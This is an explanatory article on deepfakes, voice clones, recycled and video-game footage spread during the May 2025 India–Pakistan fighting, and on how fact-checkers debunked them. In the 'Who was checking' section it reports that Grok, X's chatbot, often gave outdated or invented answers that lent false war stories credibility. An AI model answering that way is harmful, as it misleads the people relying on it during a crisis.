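# Deepfakes and AI-generated fake footage during the May 2025 India–Pakistan clashes

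## The four days of fighting and what was known at the time

In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought for four days with missiles, drones, aircraft and artillery. India calls its campaign Operation Sindoor. During the fighting, social media users and some television channels spread false pictures and video of it. AI tools generated some of this material, including deepfakes, in which a real person seems to say something they never said. In one deepfake, Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets. Other clips were old footage or recordings of video games. Both governments confirmed little about their own losses, which made it easier for the fakes to spread.

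### From Pahalgam to the ceasefire

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, nearly all of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of orchestrating the attack. Pakistan denies this and, according to BASIC's think tank report *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), calls the attack a false flag operation, meaning that India staged it to blame Pakistan. The political scientist Christopher Clary judges in *Four Days in May* (2025) that most foreign governments accepted India's conclusion, although India released little evidence for it. The Stimson Center published his day-by-day account less than three weeks after the fighting ended.

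India struck nine sites shortly after midnight on 7 May, five in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and four in the Pakistani province of Punjab. India said it hit only "terrorist infrastructure" and killed more than 100 terrorists. Pakistan said the strikes killed 40 civilians, 15 of them children. Clary doubts the Indian figure because Pakistan had ample warning of an attack and had reportedly been moving people out of likely targets.

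The strikes set off an air battle early that same morning. There is no evidence that piloted aircraft from either side crossed into the other's airspace, then or later. Neither side's ground troops invaded, although several Indian television channels announced that they had. The armies shelled each other along the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries, until the ceasefire, and more than 50 people died there.

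The drone exchanges of the next two days are harder to reconstruct. India said that Pakistan sent drones and missiles against fifteen places in northern and western India on the night of 7–8 May. Pakistan's military spokesmen denied any such attack until the last night of the conflict. Videos, eyewitness accounts and debris show beyond doubt that Indian air defences were firing on both nights. On the morning of 8 May, India sent Israeli-made Harpy and Harop drones, which seek out radars, against Pakistani air defences, and said it had disabled a radar in Lahore. Pakistan said it had shot down 25 drones, but acknowledged that four soldiers had been injured and some equipment damaged. Because their military had denied attacking, many Pakistanis saw India's response as fresh aggression. A similar exchange followed on the night of 8–9 May.

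The heaviest fighting came on the night of 9–10 May. At about 1:45 am Pakistan time, Lt Gen Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, head of the Pakistani military's media wing, Inter-Services Public Relations (ISPR), alleged that India had fired six missiles that landed on its own territory. Clary found no evidence for this. About 45 minutes later, India hit the Nur Khan air base, close enough to Islamabad to wake people there. It struck at least ten other sites that night. Commercial satellite images confirm attacks at most of the air bases India said it hit. Pakistan launched short-range ballistic missiles and drones, and claimed "major damages" at 15 Indian air bases. India acknowledged limited damage at four locations, and Clary knew of no images showing worse damage.

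A ceasefire took effect at 5 pm Indian time on 10 May. US President Donald Trump announced it first, on social media. Pakistan credited Trump with a central role, while India maintained that the two militaries had agreed to it directly. Both governments declared victory. Fewer than 200 people appear to have died in total on both sides.

### The dispute over aircraft losses

Chaudhry soon told a briefing that Pakistani forces had shot down five Indian jets on the night of 6–7 May: three French-made Rafales, a MiG-29 and a Su-30. The Express Tribune's *UK magazine listing points to loss of four Indian Rafales* (2026) gives that breakdown. Pakistan later raised the total to six.

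India would not discuss whether it had lost aircraft. Two US officials told Reuters on 8 May that Pakistan's Chinese-made J-10 fighters had brought down at least two Indian aircraft, one of them a Rafale. India had acknowledged no losses when Business Recorder carried the story as *Pakistan's Chinese-made jet brought down two Indian aircraft* (2025). On 11 May the Indian Air Force said that losses are part of combat and that all its pilots were home, which Clary calls a "non-denial denial". Reporting inside India was also risky. According to the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty*, an account of how Indian fact-checkers worked during the crisis, the authorities blocked the news site The Wire for about a day, until it took down an article on Pakistan's claim to have shot down a French-made jet.

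On 31 May, three weeks after the ceasefire, General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff, confirmed in a Bloomberg TV interview that India had lost fighter jets. He did not say how many, but called Pakistan's claim of six "absolutely incorrect", according to The Star's *India confirms it lost fighter jets in recent Pakistan conflict* (2025). He preferred to discuss the causes, and Scroll's *What is important is not the jet being down* quotes him on a "tactical mistake" that the air force identified and corrected before flying again two days later.

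Outside assessments put India's losses at between two and four aircraft:

- The Stimson Center account finds supporting evidence for up to four. It draws on a *Washington Post* investigation that located three crash sites in India and identified a Rafale and a Mirage 2000, neither of which Pakistan flies. A video of an alleged fourth site circulated later.
- Ganguly and Warren (2025), writing in *The Washington Quarterly*, call it widely accepted that India lost at least three combat aircraft and possibly four.
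- The Australian air force's Air and Space Power Centre, in *The Four-Day Near-Peer Air War*, counts two or perhaps three: a Rafale, a MiG-29 and possibly a Su-30.

The accounts disagree about which types of aircraft were lost, but every account that names types includes a Rafale. The losses are more certain than their cause, and Clary leaves open the possibility that ground-based missiles, or even India's own fire, brought down some of the aircraft.

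There is much less evidence of Pakistani losses. According to Sen (2025) in Bloomberg, India's air chief said later in 2025 that India had downed about a dozen Pakistani aircraft, including five modern fighters, but he offered no proof, and Pakistan denied that India had hit any. Clary had earlier judged similar Indian claims plausible but unsupported, and said much the same of a rumour that an Indian strike on the Bholari air base had destroyed an Erieye, a radar surveillance plane.

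Neither government has since published a full list of its losses, and the new evidence from 2026 is weak. In June the Indian Air Force invited bids for maintenance of all 36 of its Rafales. Indian officials presented the tender as proof that Pakistan had shot none of them down, according to IANS's *Disinformation debunked* (2026). But a maintenance tender is poor evidence of how many aircraft survive, and this one cannot easily outweigh wreckage. In November the aviation publisher FlightGlobal listed 32 Indian Rafales in active service, down from 35 a year earlier, and cut its count of Pakistani Erieyes from nine to seven, as Outlook India's *India's Rafales At 32, Pakistan's Erieyes At 7* (2026) noted. FlightGlobal gave no reason for the lower Rafale figure. Its database relies largely on sightings, flight tracking and public documents, and India's defence ministry objected that the numbers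 had not come from its air force, the Chinese outlet 观察者网 reported in *印度不肯公布战损，英国报告：印军“阵风”又少3架* (2026). The previous edition came out months after the fighting and still showed 35 Rafales, which makes combat losses a less likely explanation for the drop.

During the four days, viewers had no agreed figure to check new claims against. Foreign officials were saying that India had lost jets, while India said nothing. Pakistan was denying drone attacks even as people in India could see their own air defences firing at the drones. A video of a general conceding losses therefore looked like a delayed admission. Such an admission was plausible, and three weeks later a real general did concede losses on television. This explanation is an inference, since nobody measured how much the silence influenced what viewers believed, but a faked admission is more likely to be believed when real information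 is missing and people suspect their governments of hiding it.

### The kinds of fake

The false clips from the conflict were of several kinds, though news reports often labelled them all AI or deepfakes. A method that exposes one kind may not work on another.

- A deepfake is video or audio that someone has made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. A common method starts from genuine footage of a speech and uses a model to redraw the mouth to fit new words. Checkers look for the original recording and compare the two, and they watch for lips that drift out of step with the sound.
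- A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, and its maker often lays it over real video of them. Software learns the voice from recordings and can then read out any text in it. Checkers separate the sound from the picture and run it through detection programs, which estimate how likely it is to be synthetic.
- AI-generated footage shows an event with no real recording behind it. A model produces the image or clip from a written description, or from a still picture. Checkers look for objects that change shape, garbled lettering or a watermark left by the software, and ask whether anyone else filmed the same event.
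- Recycled footage is real, but from another time or place. Someone takes an old clip and gives it a new caption. Checkers search for earlier copies and match landmarks to maps and street photographs.
- Game footage is a recording of a military video game, such as Arma 3, presented as real combat. A player records the screen, and whoever passes it off as news may blur or crop the picture to hide the game's graphics. Checkers compare it with gameplay videos already online, and look for smoke and explosions that repeat too exactly.

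Reverse image search is the standard tool for identifying recycled footage. The user uploads a picture or a single frame of a video. The search engine converts it into a numerical description of its shapes and colours, then compares this with the descriptions of pictures already collected from the web. If a copy turns up from before the event, the caption is false, even if the checker doesn't know what the clip really shows. The British charity Full Fact traced a video of night-time explosions, with a caption about India's attack on Pakistan, back to at least 13 October 2023, when users described it as Israeli strikes on Gaza. That date ruled out May 2025, although Full Fact's *India-Pakistan misinformation circulates online following air strikes* (2025) says that the charity could not confirm the Gaza description.

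A reverse image search cannot find an earlier copy of a newly generated video, because none exists. It may return nothing, or only other posts of the same clip from the same day. A genuine video filmed an hour earlier would give the same results, so they are almost no help in telling whether a clip is fake. Khan (2025), in *The Information Crisis That Brought India and Pakistan to the Brink*, goes further and writes that reverse image search and the tracing of metadata (the hidden data about when and how a device made a file) no longer work on fresh synthetic visuals. That is right for footage generated entirely by a model. A deepfake built on a real press conference is a partial exception, because searching for one of its frames can still lead to the original video, which shows what the speaker actually said.

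### Who was checking

In India, small independent outlets did much of the fact-checking, including the websites Alt News and BOOM. Uzair Rizvi, a fact-checker and media trainer in Delhi, told the Reuters Institute that he had examined about 70 separate false posts by the end of 7 May, and compared the first hours to a month's worth of misinformation arriving at once. BOOM published its findings in pieces instead of waiting for a complete story. When fake videos of Indian ministers appeared, its staff extracted the audio, ran it through several detectors on Deepfake-o-meter, an open tool from the University at Buffalo, and explained the procedure to readers. Using several detectors helps because any one of them can be wrong.

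The Indian government had its own fact-checking unit, PIB Fact Check, within the Press Information Bureau. The unit could quickly say what officials had or had not announced. It was in a weaker position on aircraft losses because it belonged to a government that was refusing to give the figures. In Pakistan, Soch Fact Check and iVerify Pakistan were among the groups doing similar work.

Outside the region, newsrooms such as Reuters and *The Washington Post* gathered official sources, crash-site images and satellite pictures, while Full Fact checked posts reaching British users. Research groups worked more slowly and on a larger scale. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, where Khan is a researcher, analysed 1,200 posts from X, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube for a report on false claims from both sides.

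Many X users asked Grok, the AI chatbot built into the platform, whether Indian forces had really entered Pakistan or destroyed the port of Karachi. According to Rizvi, Grok often gave outdated or invented answers, which lent the false stories some credibility.

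## Fake footage of strikes, and how much of it was made with AI

Fake pictures of the fighting appeared within hours of India's first strikes on 7 May. Most of those that fact-checkers identified were old footage of other events, and some were recordings of video games. AI-generated images and video made up a smaller share, but one AI-generated still image of a ruined cricket stadium drew more views than any other fake strike described here.

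### Recycled and game footage

India struck Bahawalpur, a city in Pakistani Punjab, on the first night, and a video of explosions soon circulated on X as footage of the attack. In *Gaza strikes and video game clips falsely shared as 'Operation Sindoor'*, EBU Spotlight used Google Lens, a reverse image search tool, to trace it to an identical video in a 23 October 2023 post about Israel's bombing of Gaza.

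Indian channels and Pakistan's military both used footage of Gaza. *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025), the report by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (CSOH), names Aaj Tak, Business Today and News18 Bangla among the outlets that presented Israeli air strikes from 2023 as Indian strikes on Pakistan. After the first Indian strikes, the Pakistani military shared a clip that had already appeared in reports about a 2023 Israeli strike on Gaza. Television stations picked it up. The news agency AFP was among the outlets that later retracted it, according to New India Abroad's *No truce in India-Pakistan disinformation war*. A picture of an explosion often doesn't show where it happened, so it could pass for a military success in India and for an enemy attack in Pakistan. Misleading war video was also familiar in the region before 2025. DFRLab's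 *Network of South Asian Twitter accounts spreading Israel-Palestine war disinformation* (2023) describes accounts that had spread it about the Gaza war.

People shared pictures of earlier crashes as evidence of the disputed aircraft losses. BOOM's *Recycled Footage And AI Fueled Operation Sindoor Disinfo* (2025) reports that two photographs of supposedly downed Rafales showed a MiG-21 that crashed in Punjab in 2021 and a MiG-29 that crashed in Rajasthan in 2024. One post with the MiG-29 picture drew 611,300 views. When others objected, the user who posted it replied that the image was "illustrative". On the Indian side, users presented a burning Pakistani jet as a combat loss, but EBU Spotlight found that it was a training aircraft that had crashed near the Pakistani town of Vehari on 15 April.

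Small details sometimes showed that a clip was recycled. A video said to show damage at Pakistan's Nur Khan air base included a plane with "Sudan" and the name of a Sudanese airline, Tarco, on its tail. BOOM traced the video to Khartoum's airport, which the Sudanese army had captured in March 2025. India's ruling party, the BJP, posted a montage presented as missile strikes on Pakistan, but it showed Iranian missiles hitting an Israeli air base.

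The most prominent game footage was a clip from Arma 3 that a Pakistani government account posted on X on 8 May, in a montage threatening a "befitting reply" to India. The montage had drawn 2.4 million views by the time of *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), a study of false claims on X by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD). The post used the clip to illustrate a threat, and ISD does not say whether viewers took it for real combat.

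Other users posted footage from the same game with more specific claims. Several clips of air defences firing at a jet had the same purple-blue sky and unusually bright missile trails. EBU Spotlight traced one to Coffin Gaming, a Facebook page run by a streamer in New York, who had uploaded it on 19 April and labelled it as Arma 3 gameplay. The copies on X were cropped and pixelated. Some users said such clips showed a Pakistani jet going down, and another said the jet was Indian.

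### The false destruction of Karachi port

The largest false story about a strike was that India had attacked the port of Karachi, Pakistan's biggest city. At about 11 pm Indian time on 8 May, a Hindu nationalist account on X said the "entire port" was "in ashes". ISD found that the post gained 2 million views and 60,000 likes over the next four days.

Other accounts supplied pictures for the claim:

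- One post used footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia in January 2025. It received 2.9 million views.
- Another used old press photographs of the Indian aircraft carrier INS Vikrant firing a missile, and received 511,800 views.
- A drone video of scattered shipping containers showed the aftermath of an explosion on 26 April at the Iranian port of Shahid Rajaee, as Sharon, in *India strikes Karachi Port?*, established.
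- Several accounts copied the caption of a further clip word for word. The original post had close to 550,000 views, according to Alt News.

Television channels broadcast the story that same night. ISD counted at least ten Indian news channels that reported an attack on the port. Alt News' *The fictional strikes on the Karachi port* describes several of the broadcasts. India Today ran the story as an exclusive, with commentary from a retired Indian general. Aaj Tak played an air raid siren in the background, and a Zee News anchor announced, to applause, that the navy had demolished the port. ABP News mentioned nearly 12 explosions. The Bengali channel ABP Ananda showed the Philadelphia crash as damage in Karachi. It later replaced the picture in its online report without telling readers why, but kept the claim.

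News websites used a photograph of a 2023 naval drill that showed a different carrier, INS Vikramaditya. Khan and colleagues at the CSOH record that a government minister, Kiren Rijiju, also shared the story.

Aaj Tak also illustrated its false report of an Indian attack with "representational" pictures of weapons launching, which came from footage of the video game Arma 3. Pakistani outlets and social media users then falsely claimed the pictures showed Pakistan's army firing rockets near the Line of Control.

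It is unclear where the story began. ISD says the channels relied on claims already spreading on social media, but Alt News could not tell whether the channels took their pictures from social media or the other way round. The channels' posts and the viral ones are both dated 8 May, so the dates alone don't show which came first.

The port's own X account then made the confusion worse. On 9 May it posted that the port had "sustained heavy damage following a strike by India". The Karachi Port Trust, which runs the port, said that someone had hacked the account. Two reports give different sequences for that morning:

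- According to The Week's *Karachi Port Trust X account hacked* (2025), the account first denied any attack, at 8:39 am Indian time. The message about heavy damage followed at 11:43 am and the hacking notice at 12:40 pm.
- Alt News puts the damage message and the hacking notice about an hour before the denial.

The Week's account is somewhat stronger because it appeared the same day and gives a time for every post. In that version, the denial was online by early morning, and the port appeared to withdraw it before noon. ISD treats the hack as the port's allegation. The message offers some support for that allegation because it ended with the hashtag #IndianNavyAction, which a Pakistani port authority would be unlikely to use when reporting damage to its own docks.

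Evidence against the story was available early. Sidhant Sibal, foreign affairs editor of the Indian channel WION, wrote on 8 May that there had been no Indian naval action at Karachi. At 5:25 the next morning, the Pakistani journalist Sanjay Sadhwani posted a video of himself near the port. Soch Fact Check (2025) noted that a port spokesman shared footage from that evening. On 11 May an Indian vice admiral said the navy had been ready to strike targets "including Karachi, at a time of our choosing", but he did not mention any attack.

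The reports at first made some people in Karachi and Peshawar fear an imminent attack, according to *Misinformation war rages online amid India-Pakistan tensions* (Hogan, 2025). Residents later mocked the reports. Some filmed themselves drinking tea outdoors and set the videos beside the headlines. Others posted pictures of the undamaged port, according to Middle East Eye's *Social media erupts after Indian media falsely claims destruction of Pakistan's Karachi*. In India, the civil defence directorate told channels on 10 May to stop using air raid sirens, because routine use could make people less sensitive to real ones.

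### AI-generated images and video

An X post of 8 May claimed that Karachi was "in flames" and offered four videos as proof, only one of which appears to be AI-generated. Lead Stories' *Videos Do NOT Show Fires, Explosions in Pakistani Port City of Karachi* (2025) found earlier copies of the other three, including a market fire in the Pakistani town of Sadiqabad and what was probably a fire in Ghana. It found no earlier copy of the fourth, which panned across a damaged city that did not match Karachi's skyline, past a large mosque that the checkers could not find in any photograph. The mosque's neighbouring arches had different shapes, although Islamic architecture depends heavily on symmetry, and two sideways arches on one column formed a capital B.

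The image of Rawalpindi's cricket stadium reached far more people, and it was linked to a real event. On 8 May, a drone came down near the stadium hours before a Pakistan Super League match. It injured two civilians and damaged a restaurant building next to the stadium, according to a Pakistani television report quoted in *Pak X Users Claim Drone Attack Near Rawalpindi Cricket Stadium* (Alva, 2025). Soch Fact Check visited two drone crash sites in Rawalpindi.

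On 12 May, two days after the ceasefire, the X user Amitabh Chaudhary posted a picture of a burnt-out stadium with the words "Rawalpindi stadium" and the hashtag for Operation Sindoor. The post received 11.4 million views and 129,000 likes, according to Geo News' *Claims that Rawalpindi cricket stadium was destroyed in Indian attack are false*.

Fact-checkers exposed the image in three ways. First, they compared it with the real stadium. Alt News' *AI generated image shared to show destruction of Rawalpindi stadium* notes that the real stands have two tiers, while the picture shows three around a much smaller field. In the picture, a wall also merges into the ground, and nearby trees are still green despite the supposed fire. Second, they used AI detectors. Alt News got scores of 96% and 99.98% from two tools, and Trisha (2025), in *Viral Image Showing The Destruction Of Rawalpindi Cricket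 Stadium Is AI Generated*, got 97.4% from a third. These scores do not measure how often the tools are correct. Third, a Geo News reporter visited the stadium on 15 May and photographed it intact. A league match took place there on 19 May. The visit is the strongest evidence that the claim was false, since it does not depend on how the picture was made.

The fact-checkers disagree about whether the drone damaged the stadium. Alt News says part of it was damaged, citing an Indian news video of broken windows at shops and food stalls. Trisha and Geo News both cite a CNN report, but Trisha reads it as showing damage to the stadium and Geo News as showing damage nearby. Geo's account is more convincing because its reporter went there and the first reports said a neighbouring building was damaged. The real crash probably made the fake more believable, because anyone who searched for "Rawalpindi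 stadium drone" would have found genuine news reports.

It is less clear whether fake images of the Narendra Modi stadium in Ahmedabad, India, were made with AI. The Guardian's *How social media lies fuelled a rush to war* (2025) calls them fake but does not say they were AI-generated.

One pro-Pakistan video showed burning aircraft at a wrecked air base, while a voice said that Pakistan's JF-17 jets had destroyed India's Udhampur base after failing to do so in the wars of 1965 and 1971. Alam (2025), in *Udhampur airbase destroyed by Pakistani JF-17 fighter jets?*, found no earlier copy of the video. One detector rated the pictures 93% likely to be AI-generated and the sound 99%. A second, Deepfake-O-Meter, gave no clear result on the pictures, but most of its classifiers flagged the sound. More decisive evidence came from PIB Fact Check, which noted that the Indian Air Force does not fly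 the type of aircraft shown, and from satellite images taken on 12 May, which showed no visible damage at Udhampur.

Pham (2025) reported for France 24 that users in both countries also shared satellite images they had faked or altered with AI. These fakes could mislead even careful readers, since genuine satellite images were among the best evidence of which air bases India had hit.

Some AI-generated material could serve as propaganda even if nobody believed it was real. *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, found many AI-generated battle scenes on YouTube. Some showed Pakistani pilots offering tea to a captured Indian pilot, a reference to a real capture in 2019. Other AI images and videos supported a false rumour that Pakistan had captured Squadron Leader Shivangi Singh, an Indian pilot. The CSOH researchers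 call this the most sustained AI campaign from the Pakistani side. Many of the posts about captured women pilots were sexualised.

### How large AI's share was

The clearest count comes from BOOM, which published 101 fact-checks in English, Hindi and Bangla in May 2025, 69 of them about the conflict. Thirteen of the 101 were AI-related: seven on videos, three on images and three on deepfakes. About 65 dealt with old or unrelated material.

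AI therefore accounted for about 13% of everything BOOM checked that month. Its share of the conflict fact-checks was at most 19%, because BOOM does not say whether all 13 AI items were about the conflict. The AI material in BOOM's breakdown was not mainly still pictures, but the AI videos that BOOM describes show politicians apologising or conceding defeat. Fact-checkers documented only a few AI-generated videos of strikes.

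The CSOH collected more material but published no comparable figure. Its researchers took hashtags and keywords from reports by fact-checkers such as Alt News, BOOM and AFP, then searched for them in English, Hindi and Urdu to gather their 1,200 posts. They sorted the posts into categories that included recycled visuals, game footage and AI-generated content, but did not say how many fell into each. They describe recycled material as the most common technique on both sides. Because #KarachiPort was one of the search terms, the sample was bound to include posts about Karachi.

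The Digital Rights Foundation's study covers about 1,100 posts and gives no figure for the share involving AI either. It is only partly independent, because the CSOH supplied the study's data from India. Khan and colleagues at the foundation state that they did not try to measure how common disinformation was.

Even an exact count of fact-checks would not show how many people saw each fake. BOOM's total counts its article on the Rawalpindi stadium once, the same as an article on a clip that few people watched. Fact-checkers also had to choose what to examine. Recycled clips may be overrepresented because a reverse image search can identify them quickly, while an AI-generated clip takes longer to check and may never get a firm verdict.

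View counts give a different picture. These are some of the most viewed fakes of strikes and air combat that researchers and fact-checkers recorded on X:

| What the post claimed to show | How it was made | Views | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawalpindi stadium in ruins | AI-generated image | 11.4 million | Geo News |
| Karachi port after an attack | Recycled footage of a plane crash | 2.9 million | ISD |
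| Pakistan's coming reply to India | Montage with game footage | 2.4 million | ISD |
| Pakistani jets shot down over Bhuj, India | Game footage | 2.2 million | Khan and colleagues (CSOH) |
| A drone striking Rawalpindi stadium | AI-generated image | 1 million | Khan and colleagues (CSOH) |
| Operation Sindoor | Recycled footage of Gaza | 727,000 | Khan and colleagues (CSOH) |

The AI image at the top of the list has more views than the other five posts combined. But its author posted it after the ceasefire, so it cannot have influenced anyone during the four days of fighting. ISD looked for the posts with the highest engagement, so the list leaves out the many smaller recycled clips, whose combined audience nobody has measured.

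View counts on X measure how often a post was displayed, but not whether anyone believed it, and one person can account for several views. They also exclude television, which carried the Karachi story to people who never opened X, and private messages on WhatsApp and Telegram, which the Digital Rights Foundation's researchers could not observe.

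## Faked statements by military and political leaders

Faked statements made up a small part of the false material, since only 13 of BOOM's 101 fact-checks in May 2025 involved AI. But on 8 May a deepfake appeared to show Lt Gen Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, Pakistan's military spokesman, admitting the loss of two fighter jets, and at least three Indian newspapers and a television channel reported the admission as real.

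### The Chaudhry video

The video lasts 1 minute 37 seconds. Its maker took footage of a real press conference, replaced the sound with a clone of Chaudhry's voice and altered his mouth movements to match the new words.

Chaudhry appears to speak English with some Urdu. After thanking the journalists and promising "transparency", he says, "We regret to confirm that two JF-17 aircraft were lost during active duty." The JF-17 is a fighter that Pakistan developed with China. He then says in Urdu that the loss is an emotional blow, not just a matter of numbers. In Soch Fact Check's transcript, he also prays for the families of dead soldiers, urges India to choose dialogue, and says in Urdu that every household bears the burden of war. The clip ends mid-sentence as he talks about the difficult path to peace. Only one sentence includes the number of jets, and most of the rest is general language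 about sacrifice and restraint, with vague phrases such as "Pahalgam axis" that don't specify when or where the losses occurred.

The posts that fact-checkers cite date from 8 May, but it is unclear which came first. One X user, Arun Anand, captioned the video "Pakistan officially admitting huge losses". Another, Ocean Jain, added the two jets to a tally of Pakistani losses that also included an F-16 and more than 30 drones. Alt News had corrected Jain's posts several times before. The video also spread on Facebook, YouTube, Instagram and WhatsApp.

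That same day, News18 Bangla broadcast part of the video and told viewers that Pakistani officials had confirmed the loss. The Times of India ran the headline "Pakistan admits India shot down 2 of its JK-17 jets", which also got the aircraft's name wrong. It later rewrote the headline and the article, but the web address still contained the original wording. The Statesman and the Free Press Journal published similar stories and then removed them. News18 Bangla took down its video too.

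Corrections followed within about a day. The X account OSINTWarfare warned on 8 May that AI seemed to have altered the video, and The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets* repeated the warning. BOOM published Chatterjee's *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* at 1:15 pm Indian time on 9 May, and NewsMeter, another Indian fact-checking site, published Alam's *Pakistan's General admits to losing two JF-17 fighter jets* (2025) at 5 pm.

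According to an India Today article on Magzter, a digital newsstand, people shared the video "nearly 700,000 times on X" before the investigative group Bellingcat exposed it. That number almost certainly counts views. ISD found that the most successful post had 824,800 views by 14 May but only 1,300 likes, and that the next had 365,000 views and 1,500 likes. A clip with so few likes is very unlikely to have had hundreds of thousands of shares. Nighat Dad, who founded Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, told Hogan that she believed the video had undermined Pakistani morale, but she offered no measurement of this.

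Sources also disagree about which press conference the maker used. The Quint's *AI-Manipulated Clip Viral as Pakistan Confirming Shooting Down of JF-17 by India* matched the frames to Chaudhry's briefing of 8 May 2025. The Express Tribune likewise thought someone had spliced that week's briefing with fabricated material, using a crowd shot to hide the join.

The evidence that the footage came from a press conference on 27 December 2024 is much stronger. Alt News, BOOM and NewsMeter all found copies with that date, and AFP's fact-checkers traced the clip to 2024, according to New India Abroad. The fake shows journalists taking notes at 39 seconds, and Alt News found the same people in the December video, wearing the same clothes and sitting in the same order. This may be the crowd shot that The Express Tribune noticed. Soch Fact Check reviewed Chaudhry's press conferences since the Pahalgam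 attack and found no match.

### How fact-checkers exposed it

The December video was the best evidence because anyone could compare it with the fake. Alam noted that Chaudhry had spoken entirely in Urdu in it, about operations against Baloch militants. In the fake he spoke mostly English, and his accent and tone in the Urdu parts did not match the original.

Dad also told Hogan that only the Urdu dialect, and some words that Indians typically mispronounce, revealed that the video was fake. Hindi and Urdu are close enough that a Hindi speaker could write a convincing script, but some of their sounds differ. The errors suggest that the maker was more familiar with Indian speech, or that the voice software was trained more on it, but they don't identify who made the video.

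Dad called the lip sync "nearly perfect", but Alt News and The Quint both saw the mouth fall out of sync with the words. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told Chatterjee that there were "clear misalignments". He concluded that someone had modified the original picture to fit an AI-generated voice.

Fact-checkers also ran the sound through several detectors:

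- Farid's team used models trained to distinguish natural speech from synthetic speech, and these flagged the voice as AI-generated.
- BOOM used Hiya, which found only a 2% match with a live human voice.
- NewsMeter sent the clip to the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, an Indian group that examines suspected fakes for fact-checkers. Five of the seven audio classifiers on Deepfake-O-Meter gave high scores for synthetic sound.
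- Soch Fact Check used Resemble Detect, which rated the audio "fake".
- Alt News used Hive, which rated the audio 99% AI-generated but the visuals only 3%.

The two Hive results need not conflict, because nearly everything in the picture was real and the alteration affected only a small area around the mouth. But someone who tested only the picture could have judged the video genuine.

A detector's score estimates how closely a file resembles the synthetic material in the program's training data. Compression, background noise or music can distort the score, and a new voice generator may produce sound that the detector was not trained on. Alt News, The Quint and the Deepfakes Analysis Unit all used Hive, so some of the agreement between their results was not independent. Even a correct result does not show who made a clip or whether its claim is true. The scores were good evidence that Chaudhry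 had not spoken these words, but they did not rule out that Pakistan had lost two jets without announcing it.

### Fakes of Indian leaders and Donald Trump

Other deepfakes showed Indian ministers conceding defeat. In one, External Affairs Minister S. Jaishankar appeared to apologise to the world and say that India had falsely accused Pakistan of the Pahalgam attack. Jahagirdar and Ranjan's *It's CHEAPFAKE! AI-generated video of EAM Jaishankar* (2025), published by the news agency PTI on 10 May, debunked the video, and PIB Fact Check called it AI-generated the same day. The Chaudhry video was already circulating on 8 May, two days before these fact-checks, so the dates give little support to India Today's description of it as a "counter-strike of sorts" to the Jaishankar video.

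Similar videos showed Prime Minister Narendra Modi and Home Minister Amit Shah apologising for Operation Sindoor. An Urdu caption credited Operation Binyan Marsoos, Pakistan's name for its own military campaign, and asked whether Pakistanis should accept Modi's apology. The account Abubakar Qassam, which appears again in later investigations, was among those that shared the videos.

The fake apology videos were cruder than the Chaudhry video. Chowdhury (2025), in *AI Videos Of PM Modi, Amit Shah & Jaishankar Apologising To Pakistan*, describes mechanical speech and voices sharper than the leaders' own. Factly's *AI-generated videos are being falsely shared* points to distorted lips and an unrealistic glossy texture. Without citing an original recording, both rely on these faults, on detectors, and on the lack of any credible news report of an apology, which the world's media would have covered.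 Hogan mentions another AI fake in which Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, appears to admit defeat.

Two deepfakes of Donald Trump supported opposite sides. The earlier one was online by 1 May, six days before India's first strikes. In it, Trump says he wants peace but will support India and "erase Pakistan" if Pakistan attacks. Williams (2025), in *Trump did not threaten Pakistan during NY speech*, traced the footage to a September 2016 speech at the Economic Club of New York, in which Trump mentioned neither country. Of the years Trump spoke there, only 2016 matched the backdrop. One post had 793,300 views and 13,000 likes, about ten times as many likes as the biggest Chaudhry post. X labelled copies of the video as manipulated, but neither of the two leading Chaudhry posts received a Community Note.

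A deepfake video that circulated after the ceasefire appears to show Donald Trump accusing India of breaking the truce with a drone attack on Pakistani civilians, and warning of nuclear war. It had more than 344,000 views on Facebook when the charity Full Fact published *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* (2025). The footage came from a White House news conference in September 2020.

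Dominic Lees, an expert in generative AI at the University of Reading, told Full Fact that the video's maker had combined a voice clone with lip-syncing software. This left the lips blurred and the inside of the mouth without detail, and the speech had an odd rhythm. Lees said that makers of such videos nearly always add music to cover faults in the voice.

### Doctored speeches after the ceasefire

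Fake admissions of Indian losses continued after the fighting stopped. On 9 August 2025, India's air chief claimed that India had shot down six Pakistani aircraft. Two days later, the X account The Whistle Blower (@InsiderWB) posted a video in which General Upendra Dwivedi, the Indian army chief, appeared to say that India had lost six jets and 250 soldiers. Pakistan also put the number of Indian aircraft it had destroyed at six.

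Nearly all of the 40-second clip was genuine. It came from a speech about technology and future wars that Dwivedi gave at the engineering institute IIT Madras on 4 August, according to *No, Indian Army Chief Did Not Admit Losing Six Jets* (Alphonso, 2025). iVerify Pakistan, in a fact-check published in Dawn, found that only the part from about 20 to 25 seconds was false. The speech sped up there and the lips stopped matching. In the full recording, Dwivedi goes straight from the sentence before the insertion to the one after it. Soch Fact Check got the same result from Hiya, which rated other parts of the clip as authentic. A single score for the whole video could be misleading when the edit is this short, so checkers need to test the clip in segments.

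The post received 140,700 views. Jan Achakzai, a former provincial minister in Pakistan, also shared the clip. Pakistani fact-checkers corrected this false claim that favoured their own country, as Indian fact-checkers had done with the Chaudhry video.

In September, someone altered a recording of a talk that General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff, had given to schoolchildren in Ranchi. In the real talk, Chauhan said India struck at about 1:30 am on 7 May because its forces were confident they could collect images at night and wanted to avoid civilian casualties. In the fake, he says that India expected Pakistan's air force to be asleep and that "our four Rafales fell". A post dated 18 September, the day of the talk, called him the army chief and said he had admitted this "once again". Chauhan had acknowledged losses in May without giving a number, so the false figure could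 pass for a further detail. The post had 59,600 views. iVerify's fact-check in Dawn found that the tone and background noise changed partway through the recording.

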